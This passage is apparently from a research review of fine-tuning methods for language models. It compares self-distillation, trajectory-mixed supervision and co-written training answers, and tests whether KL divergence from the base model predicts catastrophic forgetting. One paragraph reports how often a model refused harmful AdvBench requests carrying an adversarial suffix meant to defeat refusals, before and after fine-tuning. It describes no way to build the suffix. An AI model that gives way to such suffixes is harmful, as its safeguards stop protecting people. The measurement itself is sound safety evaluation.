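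*iSDFT* (2026) points out that two methods of this kind are both called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) rewrite the training answers once, before training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) grade new samples from the student throughout training.

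### Rewriting the reference answers

Yang and colleagues give the starting model each question with its reference answer and ask it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, they keep the original solution if the rewritten one reaches a different final answer. They then run ordinary SFT on the new dataset.

Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA. The table gives scores in percent after training on each of three tasks. The last column shows the share of replies that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

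| Training task and answers | Tool calls | Arithmetic | Programming | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 66.0 |
| Tool calls, original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 35.5 |
| Tool calls, rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 67.7 |
| Arithmetic, original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 23.4 |
| Arithmetic, rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 66.7 |
| Programming, original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 76.5 |
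| Programming, rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 76.1 |

Rewriting the answers barely lowered scores on the target tasks and prevented most of the losses on other tasks after training on tool calls or arithmetic. It helped much less after training on programming, where the tool-call score still fell from 19.6% to 8.0%. Rewriting also prevented only part of the drop in safety. When harmful requests carried a suffix designed to defeat refusals, the starting model responded safely 88.9% of the time. Training on arithmetic lowered this to 54.8% with the original answers and 65.6% with the rewritten ones.

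To link the shift with forgetting, Yang and colleagues varied the share of rewritten answers from none to all. As the share rose, the tuned model's responses became more like the starting model's, its weights changed less, and its scores on other tasks improved. This shows only a correlation between similarity and forgetting, since changing the share could affect each separately. They measured similarity using responses to harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset used in the safety tests. A model that stops refusing these requests becomes both less similar to the starting model and less safe, so part of the link between similarity and safety comes from how similarity was measured.

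Rewriting depends on what the model can already do. If the model's rewrites fail mainly on hard questions, the fallback uses the original answers for those questions, where their wording may be least familiar to the model. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a rewriting model with RL instead of using a fixed prompt. More of its rewrites pass the check, and the model trained on them forgets less. Rewriting can also change an answer's meaning, so *RAFT* (2026) measures the semantic similarity between the original and rewritten answers.

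A rewritten answer also isn't quite the model's own, because the model wrote it with the reference in its prompt. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this method on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning and answer with a stronger model's answer in its prompt. SFT on these outputs lowered its score from 49.6% to 43.4% on one programming benchmark and from 69.2% to 62.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition.

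### A teacher with the demonstration in its prompt

Shenfeld and colleagues use the fact that a model can often do a task better with an example in its prompt. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct made the right tool call 42% of the time without an example and 100% of the time with the matching one. The model could have reached 100% by copying the example, so the researchers read 50 of the responses and found valid reasoning in all of them.

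Their method turns this difference into a training signal. Each update works as follows:

1. The student receives only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives the question, the demonstration and an instruction to give a response of its own. It writes nothing. It only computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the student's answer.
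3. The loss compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and its gradient updates only the student.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the student's, between 1% and 5% in the settings tried.

The derivation uses KL(student || teacher), but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(teacher || student) worked best in practice. That version replaces SFT's one-hot target with the teacher's distribution, so the gradient on the logits is the student's distribution minus the teacher's.

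In the three-answer example, suppose a demonstration of B changes the model's probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). The first update changes the logits of A, B and C in the proportions −0.10, +0.15 and −0.05, compared with −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 for SFT on B. A student that matched this teacher would be right 95% of the time, and its KL from the base model would be 0.06 nats, compared with 0.68 for SFT.

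In this example, the soft target provides all the protection. When the answer is one token long, the update is the same whichever answer the student samples. Sampling from the student affects the update only from the second token onward, because the tokens already sampled determine which partial answers the teacher scores.

The method can also be read as RL without an external reward. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration $c$ in its prompt is close to the best policy near the current one. The implied reward for a response is then

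$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A token's reward is positive if the demonstration makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely. The student's mistakes therefore act as negative examples, even though the dataset contains only good answers.

### Results and costs

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Each cell gives accuracy on the target task, then the average on six general benchmarks. "SFT with repair" adds a second stage, proposed by Thinking Machines, in which the original model grades the tuned model's answers to general prompts.

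| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT with repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Self-distillation had the highest target accuracy on all three tasks and lost at most one point of general ability on average. After training on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, but an improvement in programming partly offset this loss in the average. A model trained on the three tasks in turn with self-distillation kept its earlier skills, while one trained with SFT lost them.

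The gap in forgetting between SFT and self-distillation is probably due partly to tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by target accuracy alone. When Joshi and colleagues also considered retention, SFT did about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use.

Self-distillation has a clearer advantage when demonstrations omit the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. SFT on answers without reasoning lowered this to 23.5% and cut the average response from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. Self-distillation from the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. The teacher still reasons in its usual way when given a short answer, so the student isn't trained to stop reasoning.

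On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also had the teacher write a fixed set of answers, then trained the student to imitate either the text or the teacher's token probabilities. Both versions did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than the method that grades the student's own samples, so a good teacher accounted for only part of the benefit.

Because the model writes those samples during training, the method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. However, it needs only one answer to each prompt, while GRPO needs a group.

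### Limits of self-teaching

The teacher's quality depends on how well the model can learn from its prompt. On chemistry, self-distillation scored lower than SFT with a 3B model, but four points higher with a 7B model and seven points higher with a 14B model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. A teacher that largely keeps the model's usual way of answering protects old behaviour, so it gives little help when that behaviour needs to change.

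The student can also pick up habits that make sense only with the teacher's prompt, such as opening with "Based on the text...". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed this habit. More seriously, copying the teacher can harm reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation sometimes lowered performance in mathematics, by as much as 40%. They trace the drop to the teacher's prompt, which contains so much information that the teacher stops expressing uncertainty. The student copies this confidence without having the information, and does worse on unfamiliar problems where expressing doubt and changing course would have helped.

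The teacher must also change slowly. Training was stable with a frozen base model as the teacher, but the student learned less. Training diverged when the student's current weights served as the teacher. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found similar instability in a related method, self-distillation policy optimization. When they trained models on successive tasks, the method caused more forgetting than GRPO and sometimes collapsed, as teacher and student amplified each other's artifacts. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves that self-distillation avoids forgetting in a simplified model of reasoning, but that guarantee evidently doesn't hold for every on-policy version in practice.

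### The challenge from Gold-Conditioned Distillation

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, question whether the student needs to write anything. Their method, *Gold-Conditioned Distillation* (GCD), also uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher, with the reference answer in its prompt and an instruction to repeat it. But the two models' predictions are compared along the reference answer itself:

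$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCD}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer. No model generates text during training, so GCD keeps the soft targets but drops the on-policy samples.

The researchers compared it with SFT and with the method of Shenfeld and colleagues on tool use, science questions and recent news. The news data had 400 questions about events after the models' training cutoff. The models were trained on paraphrased questions and answers and tested on the originals. Each cell shows accuracy on the target task, then the average on five general benchmarks.

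| Model and target | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation on student samples | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, tools | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Base, tools | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tools | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3 8B Base, tools | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |
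| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, news | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 | 38.0 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3 4B Base, news | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 38.8 / 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, news | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

GCD usually taught the model more than SFT did, but it had little effect on forgetting. Its general scores ranged from 0.3 points below SFT's to 1.4 points above. Token probabilities in the 3B model after tool-use training help explain why. At positions where even the teacher had low confidence in the reference token, GCD still removed most of the original model's distribution. The combined probability of the original model's five most likely tokens at each position fell from 0.88 to 0.10 under GCD and 0.05 under SFT. The reference token's average probability rose from 0.10 in the original model to 0.86 under GCD and 0.94 under SFT.

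Training on student samples preserved more general ability than GCD in six of the seven rows, usually while learning less. The clearest result in its favour is for Qwen3 4B on tool use, where the model gained 24.8 points and lost 1.6 elsewhere, compared with 26.8 and 5.0 under SFT. This suggests that the student's own samples reduce forgetting beyond the effect of soft targets. But the larger Qwen3 model forgot more with this method than with SFT, mostly because its IFEval score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%.

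When Llama was trained on tool use, self-distillation oddly lowered its accuracy on that same task from 52.6% to 35.1%, and on biology questions from 70.8% to 43.9%. Every method used the same learning rate for a given model, and that rate may have been wrong for self-distillation. Zhu and colleagues tried other rates, from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, but only on the news task, where the best one helped only slightly and GCD, at its single setting, stayed ahead of them all. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the failure to learn news, but it could still explain the tool-use results.

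### When the student does not know the answer

On the news questions, the student almost always starts with a wrong answer. It can still learn the right token at the position where it first goes wrong, because a teacher with access to the answer can give that token a high probability there. After that point, the teacher is predicting how to continue a mistake, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes its signal noisy.

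The direction of the KL matters even more for new facts than it does for skills. If $p_k$ is the student's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ is the teacher's, the gradient on that token's logit with KL(student || teacher) is

$$p_k \left( \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \right)$$

The factor $p_k$ makes the push tiny for a token to which the student assigns a very low probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.9. The push on its logit is about 0.009, compared with 0.9 when the KL runs from teacher to student. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the KL in GCD, accuracy on the news questions fell from 38.0% to 11.0%, even though training still followed the correct answers.

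Yet Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model new facts with student samples. The facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The self-distilled model answered 89% of test questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that relied on the facts less directly, such as which countries needed international aid, the figures were 98% and 80%.

In the disaster experiment, the teacher's prompt contained the whole article and a worked answer. Accuracy fell to 75% with only the article, and was lower still with only the answer. The teacher in the news experiment had only a short answer. The disaster data also contained many questions about each event, while the news data had 400 questions in all. So a student that can't yet answer the questions may still learn from its own samples, but it seems to need many questions about the same facts and a teacher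 with detailed information in its prompt.

### Answers from earlier checkpoints

In Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), Khan and colleagues train a new copy of the base model on answers from ten checkpoints of an SFT run, mixed with the original references. Each checkpoint generates one answer to every prompt, and the references make up a quarter of the mixture. TMS needs neither a teacher that reads the demonstrations nor sampling during the final run.

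The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. The researchers trained on each of six tasks separately and measured the average loss on the other five. "Finished model" means SFT on answers from the end of the first run.

| Source of answers | Target accuracy | Loss on other target tasks | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9 | – | 80.5 |
| Original references (SFT) | 70.2 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
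| Starting model (Self-SFT) | 67.1 | 29.3 | 51.8 |
| Finished model | 69.1 | 35.1 | 45.2 |
| Ten checkpoints (TMS) | 70.8 | 2.3 | 79.2 |
| Current model (GRPO) | 70.8 | 1.9 | 80.2 |

TMS nearly matched GRPO on both learning and retention. It needs no reward, but it needs a complete SFT run, ten answers to every prompt and a second run. The first run also has to succeed. When the researchers used only the first three checkpoints, average target accuracy fell to 64.7%, because those models had not yet learned the tasks well.

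Why TMS works is less clear. Khan and colleagues credit answers that stay close to the model as it changes. But answers from only the last four checkpoints gave a target accuracy of 71.9% and a loss of 2.0 points on other tasks, while answers from the finished model, which should be similar, caused a loss of 35.1 points. Some of this difference could come from the variety of answers to each prompt, or from the original references that make up a quarter of the mixture. Khan and colleagues also say that late checkpoints can bring back some forgetting on their held-out tests, but they give no figures.

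The SFT baseline also used a high learning rate. For the 3B model it was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate that worked well for Lin, Wang and colleagues on medical calculations. TMS retained old abilities at the same rate, which is useful in itself, but SFT at a lower rate might have closed much of the gap.

### Teacher and student writing together

In TESSY, a method from Huang and colleagues, a stronger teacher model and the student write each training answer together. The teacher writes the *capability tokens*, such as code, numbers and solution steps, while the student writes the *style tokens*, such as "Okay, let's see" or "wait". The student therefore learns a better solution without having to adopt the teacher's style.

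The student starts by writing up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the style tokens end, and the program deletes everything after that point. The teacher continues from there, and a second classifier cuts off the teacher's text where style tokens begin. The student and teacher alternate until the reasoning is complete, and then the student writes the final answer alone. The student is then trained on the finished text with ordinary SFT.

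The main experiment used 80,000 programming examples, with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming, GPQA tests science, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition.

| Training answers | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 69.2 |
| Teacher only | 36.6 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 66.5 |
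| Student's best of five | 48.0 | 18.3 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Student and teacher (TESSY) | 55.4 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 70.1 |

SFT on the teacher's answers made the student worse at programming, the task it was being trained on. SFT on the student's own best answers did little harm but produced almost no improvement. TESSY raised scores on the two programming tests by six to seven points. Scores on the other tests changed little, but those tests covered only mathematics and science.

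The teacher wrote up to 78% of the tokens, so keeping the student's wording for a minority of tokens was enough to avoid the damage. But TESSY changes more than style, because the student's phrases also seem to lead the teacher to finish sooner. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the co-written answers scored about 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher's own answers, and the teacher caught up only when its limit was raised to 64,000. A student trained on the teacher's longer answers might therefore reach the token limit before finishing more often, which would lower its score even if it had lost no knowledge.

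A related model's style can work almost as well as the model's own. Qwen3-8B scored only 1.9 points lower on OJBench when it trained on answers co-written by the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B than when it trained on answers it had co-written itself. It scored 16.7 points lower when it trained on the teacher's answers, so most of the benefit came from a style that the two Qwen models share.

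## Whether distance from the base model predicts forgetting

Most remedies for forgetting try to keep a model close to its base model while it learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim that this closeness determines how much the model forgets. According to their "empirical forgetting law", KL divergence from the base model, measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts the fall in performance on other tasks, whatever the training method. If this is right, a developer could use this one number to estimate forgetting during training. Testing every old ability is impossible because nobody can list them all.

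### ParityMNIST

RL on a language model takes a lot of compute and is hard to run to convergence, so Shenfeld and colleagues first looked for the relation in a small image classifier. Their task, ParityMNIST, uses MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network answers with a digit, which is correct if it and the digit in the image are both even or both odd. An image of a 4 therefore has five correct labels: 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The network can reach perfect accuracy with many different distributions over these labels, just as a language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways.

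The old task was FashionMNIST, in which the network recognises ten types of clothing. An extra input indicated which task the network was doing. The researchers first trained the network on 500 images from each dataset, choosing each ParityMNIST label at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured forgetting on FashionMNIST.

They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, against SFT on several sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. They collected about 500 results per method by varying the learning rate, its schedule and the number of epochs, and by saving checkpoints during training.

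As in the three-answer example, equally accurate networks can end up at very different distances from the base. Suppose a network starts with five equally likely correct labels and improves from 90% to 95% accuracy. Its KL from the base is 0.02 nats if those labels stay equally likely, about 1.3 nats if nearly all the probability goes to two of them, and about 1.9 nats if it goes to one.

The two SFT labellings led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL from base, the results for both labellings and for RL fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Similarly, single updates that changed the KL more also tended to point more in the direction that raises the loss on FashionMNIST.

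### Other possible predictors

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change.

| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(base \|\| tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned \|\| base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
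| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

(Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, so almost any measure of change should correlate with forgetting to some extent. This shared growth can't explain the whole result, because weights also move further as training continues, yet weight change predicted forgetting much less well. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones did. Even weighting the changes by Fisher information from the old task's inputs gave only 0.58. For small updates, this measure approximates the KL on the old task, so the low score may mean that many updates were too large for the approximation.

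The researchers also considered whether RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. They found that RL's updates appeared sparse because of bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small changes to a weight round to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, and performance stayed the same.

The evidence for one order of the KL over the other is weak. Shenfeld and colleagues write that no alternative approached the predictive power of KL(base || tuned), but 0.93 is close to 0.96. Many of the results also come from checkpoints of the same run, so they are less informative than results from the same number of separate runs.

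### The oracle labelling

If KL from base determines forgetting, SFT should cause the least forgetting when its labels keep that KL as low as possible. For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the distribution $q$ with the smallest KL(base || $q$) among those that always give a correct answer. They call $q$ the *oracle distribution* and drew SFT labels from it.

Since KL from base is infinite for any distribution that rules out the wrong labels, the problem has a finite solution only if the comparison covers just the set $S$ of correct labels. It then amounts to maximising

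$$\sum_{y \in S} \pi_0(y) \log q(y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base network, and the maximum is at $q(y) = \pi_0(y)/\pi_0(S)$. The oracle therefore keeps the base network's preferences among the correct labels and removes the wrong ones. Rejection sampling from the base network gives the same distribution.

SFT on the oracle labels retained more of the old task than RL did and gave the best trade-off in the experiment. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's own trade-off. So in this setting, imitation causes no more forgetting than RL if the network imitates the right distribution.

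The oracle result supports the law, but it doesn't show that KL(base || tuned) is the best measure. The oracle's labels also minimise KL(tuned || base), and they probably require little change by most other measures too. They should also resemble the random correct labels from the network's original training, so SFT on them is close to continuing that training.

### A weaker relation in language models

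In the language-model experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the fit's errors average zero. But the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, so this doesn't show that the errors are only noise.

Chen and colleagues tested the law on the two smaller models from their comparison of SFT and RL. They estimated KL from the base model using 100 examples from each target task's evaluation set. Each cell shows the KL, then the average drop in percentage points on non-target tasks.

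| Model and target | Self-SFT | SFT on 70B teacher | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

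GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. The correlation across all 18 runs was 0.52, which means a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variance. KL was much worse at predicting which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more. In four of the six rows, the version with the higher KL forgot less. For Llama on MMLU, Self-SFT had the lower KL (39.3 against 48.4) but the larger drop (34.6 points against 28.9). Some of the closer reversals could be noise, given the small samples. But the correlation falls to 0.37 without the GRPO runs, so the gap between RL and SFT accounts for much of it, and the two methods differ in other ways as well.

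The KL also varies greatly between tasks. For the same model and method, it is 17 to 300 times as large on Countdown as on MMLU, but forgetting differs far less. Values in the hundreds are almost certainly totals over whole responses, so response length probably contributes to the difference. Taking the logarithm of the KL reduces the influence of the largest values but raises the correlation only to 0.62.

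The relation was no clearer when models learned from documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used several methods to train models on 5,000 synthetic news-style passages or 3,226 biomedical documents, and measured per-token KL on the training text. For two models and both sets of documents, they correlated this KL with losses in instruction following and mathematics. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each used only six points, so a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results therefore neither support nor refute the law.

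A comparison of two reward-based methods is more of a problem for a law that is supposed to hold for any method. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with an evolution strategy, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown. The evolution strategy adds random noise to copies of the model, scores the copies, and moves the weights towards the noise that worked well. Under this method, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell as the KL rose, and kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable over a broader range of KL. After 500 iterations, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far under the evolution strategy as under GRPO. Weight change therefore separated these two methods well, although it predicted forgetting poorly in ParityMNIST.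 The comparison covers one model, measures forgetting on one benchmark, and includes no SFT.

Replay is another reason to expect exceptions. In the digit-manipulation experiments of Marek and colleagues, replay removed the forgetting while the model still learned each new task. Two models can therefore give similar answers on the new task, and so probably have a similar KL there, while only the one trained with replay keeps its old abilities. KL on the new task doesn't measure how replay affects answers to old prompts.

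Some researchers already rely on the law. *GFT* (2026), which proposes a method that combines imitation with rewards, uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. Its results fit the law, since SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting. Wang and colleagues, in *Denser ≠ Better*, assume the law when they derive how much extra forgetting a mismatched teacher causes, so their derivation is only as reliable as the law.

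### A circuit study with the opposite ranking

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a case where the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the base model than the SFT model did, but retained more of its old abilities. The paper proposes that retention depends on preserving *circuits*, the sets of internal components that carry out a task.

It looked for circuits among the attention heads of Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which move information between positions in the text. The method compares the model's activity on a chemistry question with its activity on an altered version, with the answer options, the molecule or the type of task swapped. Each head $h$ gets a mask $m_h$ between 0 and 1 that blends the two:

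$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\, a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\, a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

Training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \tilde{a}) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

The first term rewards masks that make the model give the target answer for the swap, and the second keeps the number of active masks small. The heads whose masks remain active form the circuit.

The base model's circuit had 297 of the 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the base circuit, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68%. Random sets of heads of the same sizes would include about 46% and 51% of the base circuit by chance, so the SFT model's overlap is only slightly above chance, and the RL model's is clearly above it.

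However, the circuits are for the new task, chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly show that the circuits for old abilities survived. The RL model also had more training in total, because it started from the SFT model. The study defines KL on the retention tasks, so it doesn't directly test a law about KL on the new task.

A larger KL on old tasks can accompany better retention, because different wording need not be worse. Khan and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average score on a held-out task can change by at most

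$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x))}\right]$$

where the prompts $x$ come from the held-out task. This is only an upper limit. If the KL is 0.5 nats on every prompt, the limit is already 1, the largest change possible. The theorem also gives no limit based on KL from the new task's prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

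### The order of the two distributions

The theorem that RL converges to the nearest perfect policy uses KL(tuned || base), while the best predictor of forgetting in ParityMNIST was KL(base || tuned). If the network can represent any distribution, the oracle distribution is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model under both measures, so the mismatch doesn't matter, but it can matter for models that still make mistakes.

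In the three-answer example, the B-heavy model (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and an A-only model (0.9499, 0.0001, 0.05) are both right 95% of the time.

| Model | KL(base \|\| tuned) | KL(tuned \|\| base) |
|---|---|---|
| B-heavy | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| A-only | 2.20 | 0.40 |

KL(base || tuned) is larger for the A-only model because that model has almost stopped giving B, which the base model gave 30% of the time. KL(tuned || base) is smaller because A was already the base model's most common answer. RL can shift a model this way by making its most common answer even more common, so a small KL(tuned || base), which the theorem uses, doesn't guarantee a small KL(base || tuned), which the law uses.

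### Estimating KL from samples

In ParityMNIST, the exact KL for an image is a sum over ten labels. That isn't possible for a language model, so a common approach is to sample $n$ responses from the base model, score each under both models, and average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_i)$$

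For KL(tuned || base), the responses must come from the tuned model, and the ratio is the other way up.

This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. For the B-heavy model, 100 samples give a standard error of 0.16 nats around the true value of 1.23, which is good enough for most purposes. For the trimmed model, which keeps the base model's preference between A and B, the standard error of 0.022 is slightly larger than the true KL of 0.021, so about one estimate in five would be negative, although the true KL never is. Small samples also miss rare behaviour. If the base model does something in one response out of 1,000, 100 samples have only about a 10% chance of including it.

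*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. The responses are still random, but the KL at each position no longer depends on which token was sampled there, and the estimate can't be negative.

Another common estimator averages $r - 1 - \log r$, which is never negative, where $r$ is the ratio of the tuned model's probability for a token to the base model's. But according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the right model. On tokens from elsewhere, such as a dataset's reference answers, it doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. An exact sum over the vocabulary avoids this problem at each position, but averaging those sums over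 reference answers still includes contexts that the base model might rarely reach.

Response length complicates comparisons of KL between tasks. A steady difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 20 tokens and 100 nats over 2,000. Dividing by length makes those two cases equal, but it can hide a change at one decisive token. A difference of 2 nats there averages 0.1 nats per token in a 20-token answer and 0.001 in a 2,000-token answer. A KL value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the responses, how long they were, and whether the value is a total or an average.

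### What other measurements can detect

KL can detect a shift before any benchmark score changes, and large values may be a useful warning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral models in 48 settings, most of which gave a per-token KL between 0.02 and 0.3. Above 0.3, the models' helpfulness scores collapsed. But KL doesn't distinguish a harmless change of phrasing from a harmful change of answer, or show which abilities are at risk.

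Accuracy on non-target tasks measures the harm directly and can show which abilities it affects. In the experiments of Padmanabhan and colleagues, fine-tuning mainly damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, the abilities that post-training had improved most. The correlation between a task's earlier gain and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Accuracy tests miss changes in abilities they don't cover and changes that don't affect the score, such as a switch from one valid answer to another. Formatting errors and answers cut off at the length limit can also lower the score.

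Token-level divergence can be measured on only the part of an answer that matters. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on factual questions about places. They compared the models only at the first answer token, where the base model often gave high probability to filler words such as "the". To exclude these, they took the tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, and computed KL(tuned || base).

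This divergence on facts the base model knew well fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then rose with larger sets. Accuracy fell as the divergence rose. Accuracy on well-known facts was 83.5% after training on 1,920 facts the base model hadn't known, compared with 93.2% after training on facts it knew well.

This is weaker evidence for the forgetting law than it may seem, because the researchers measured divergence and accuracy on the same questions. If the base model already answers a question correctly, moving far from its answer will usually lower accuracy. The divergence measure also misses changes after the first token. If the base model's preferred answer drops out of the tuned model's top ten, the calculation leaves it out, although KL from base would count that loss heavily.

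Yang and colleagues compared the text of the two models' responses when they tested rewritten training answers. This method needs no access to probabilities, and it can detect changes in tone, length or willingness to refuse that a user would notice. But it covers only the sampled responses, and rewording can look like damage. The comparison can also miss a small but serious error, since two answers that differ only in the dose of a drug may look almost identical.

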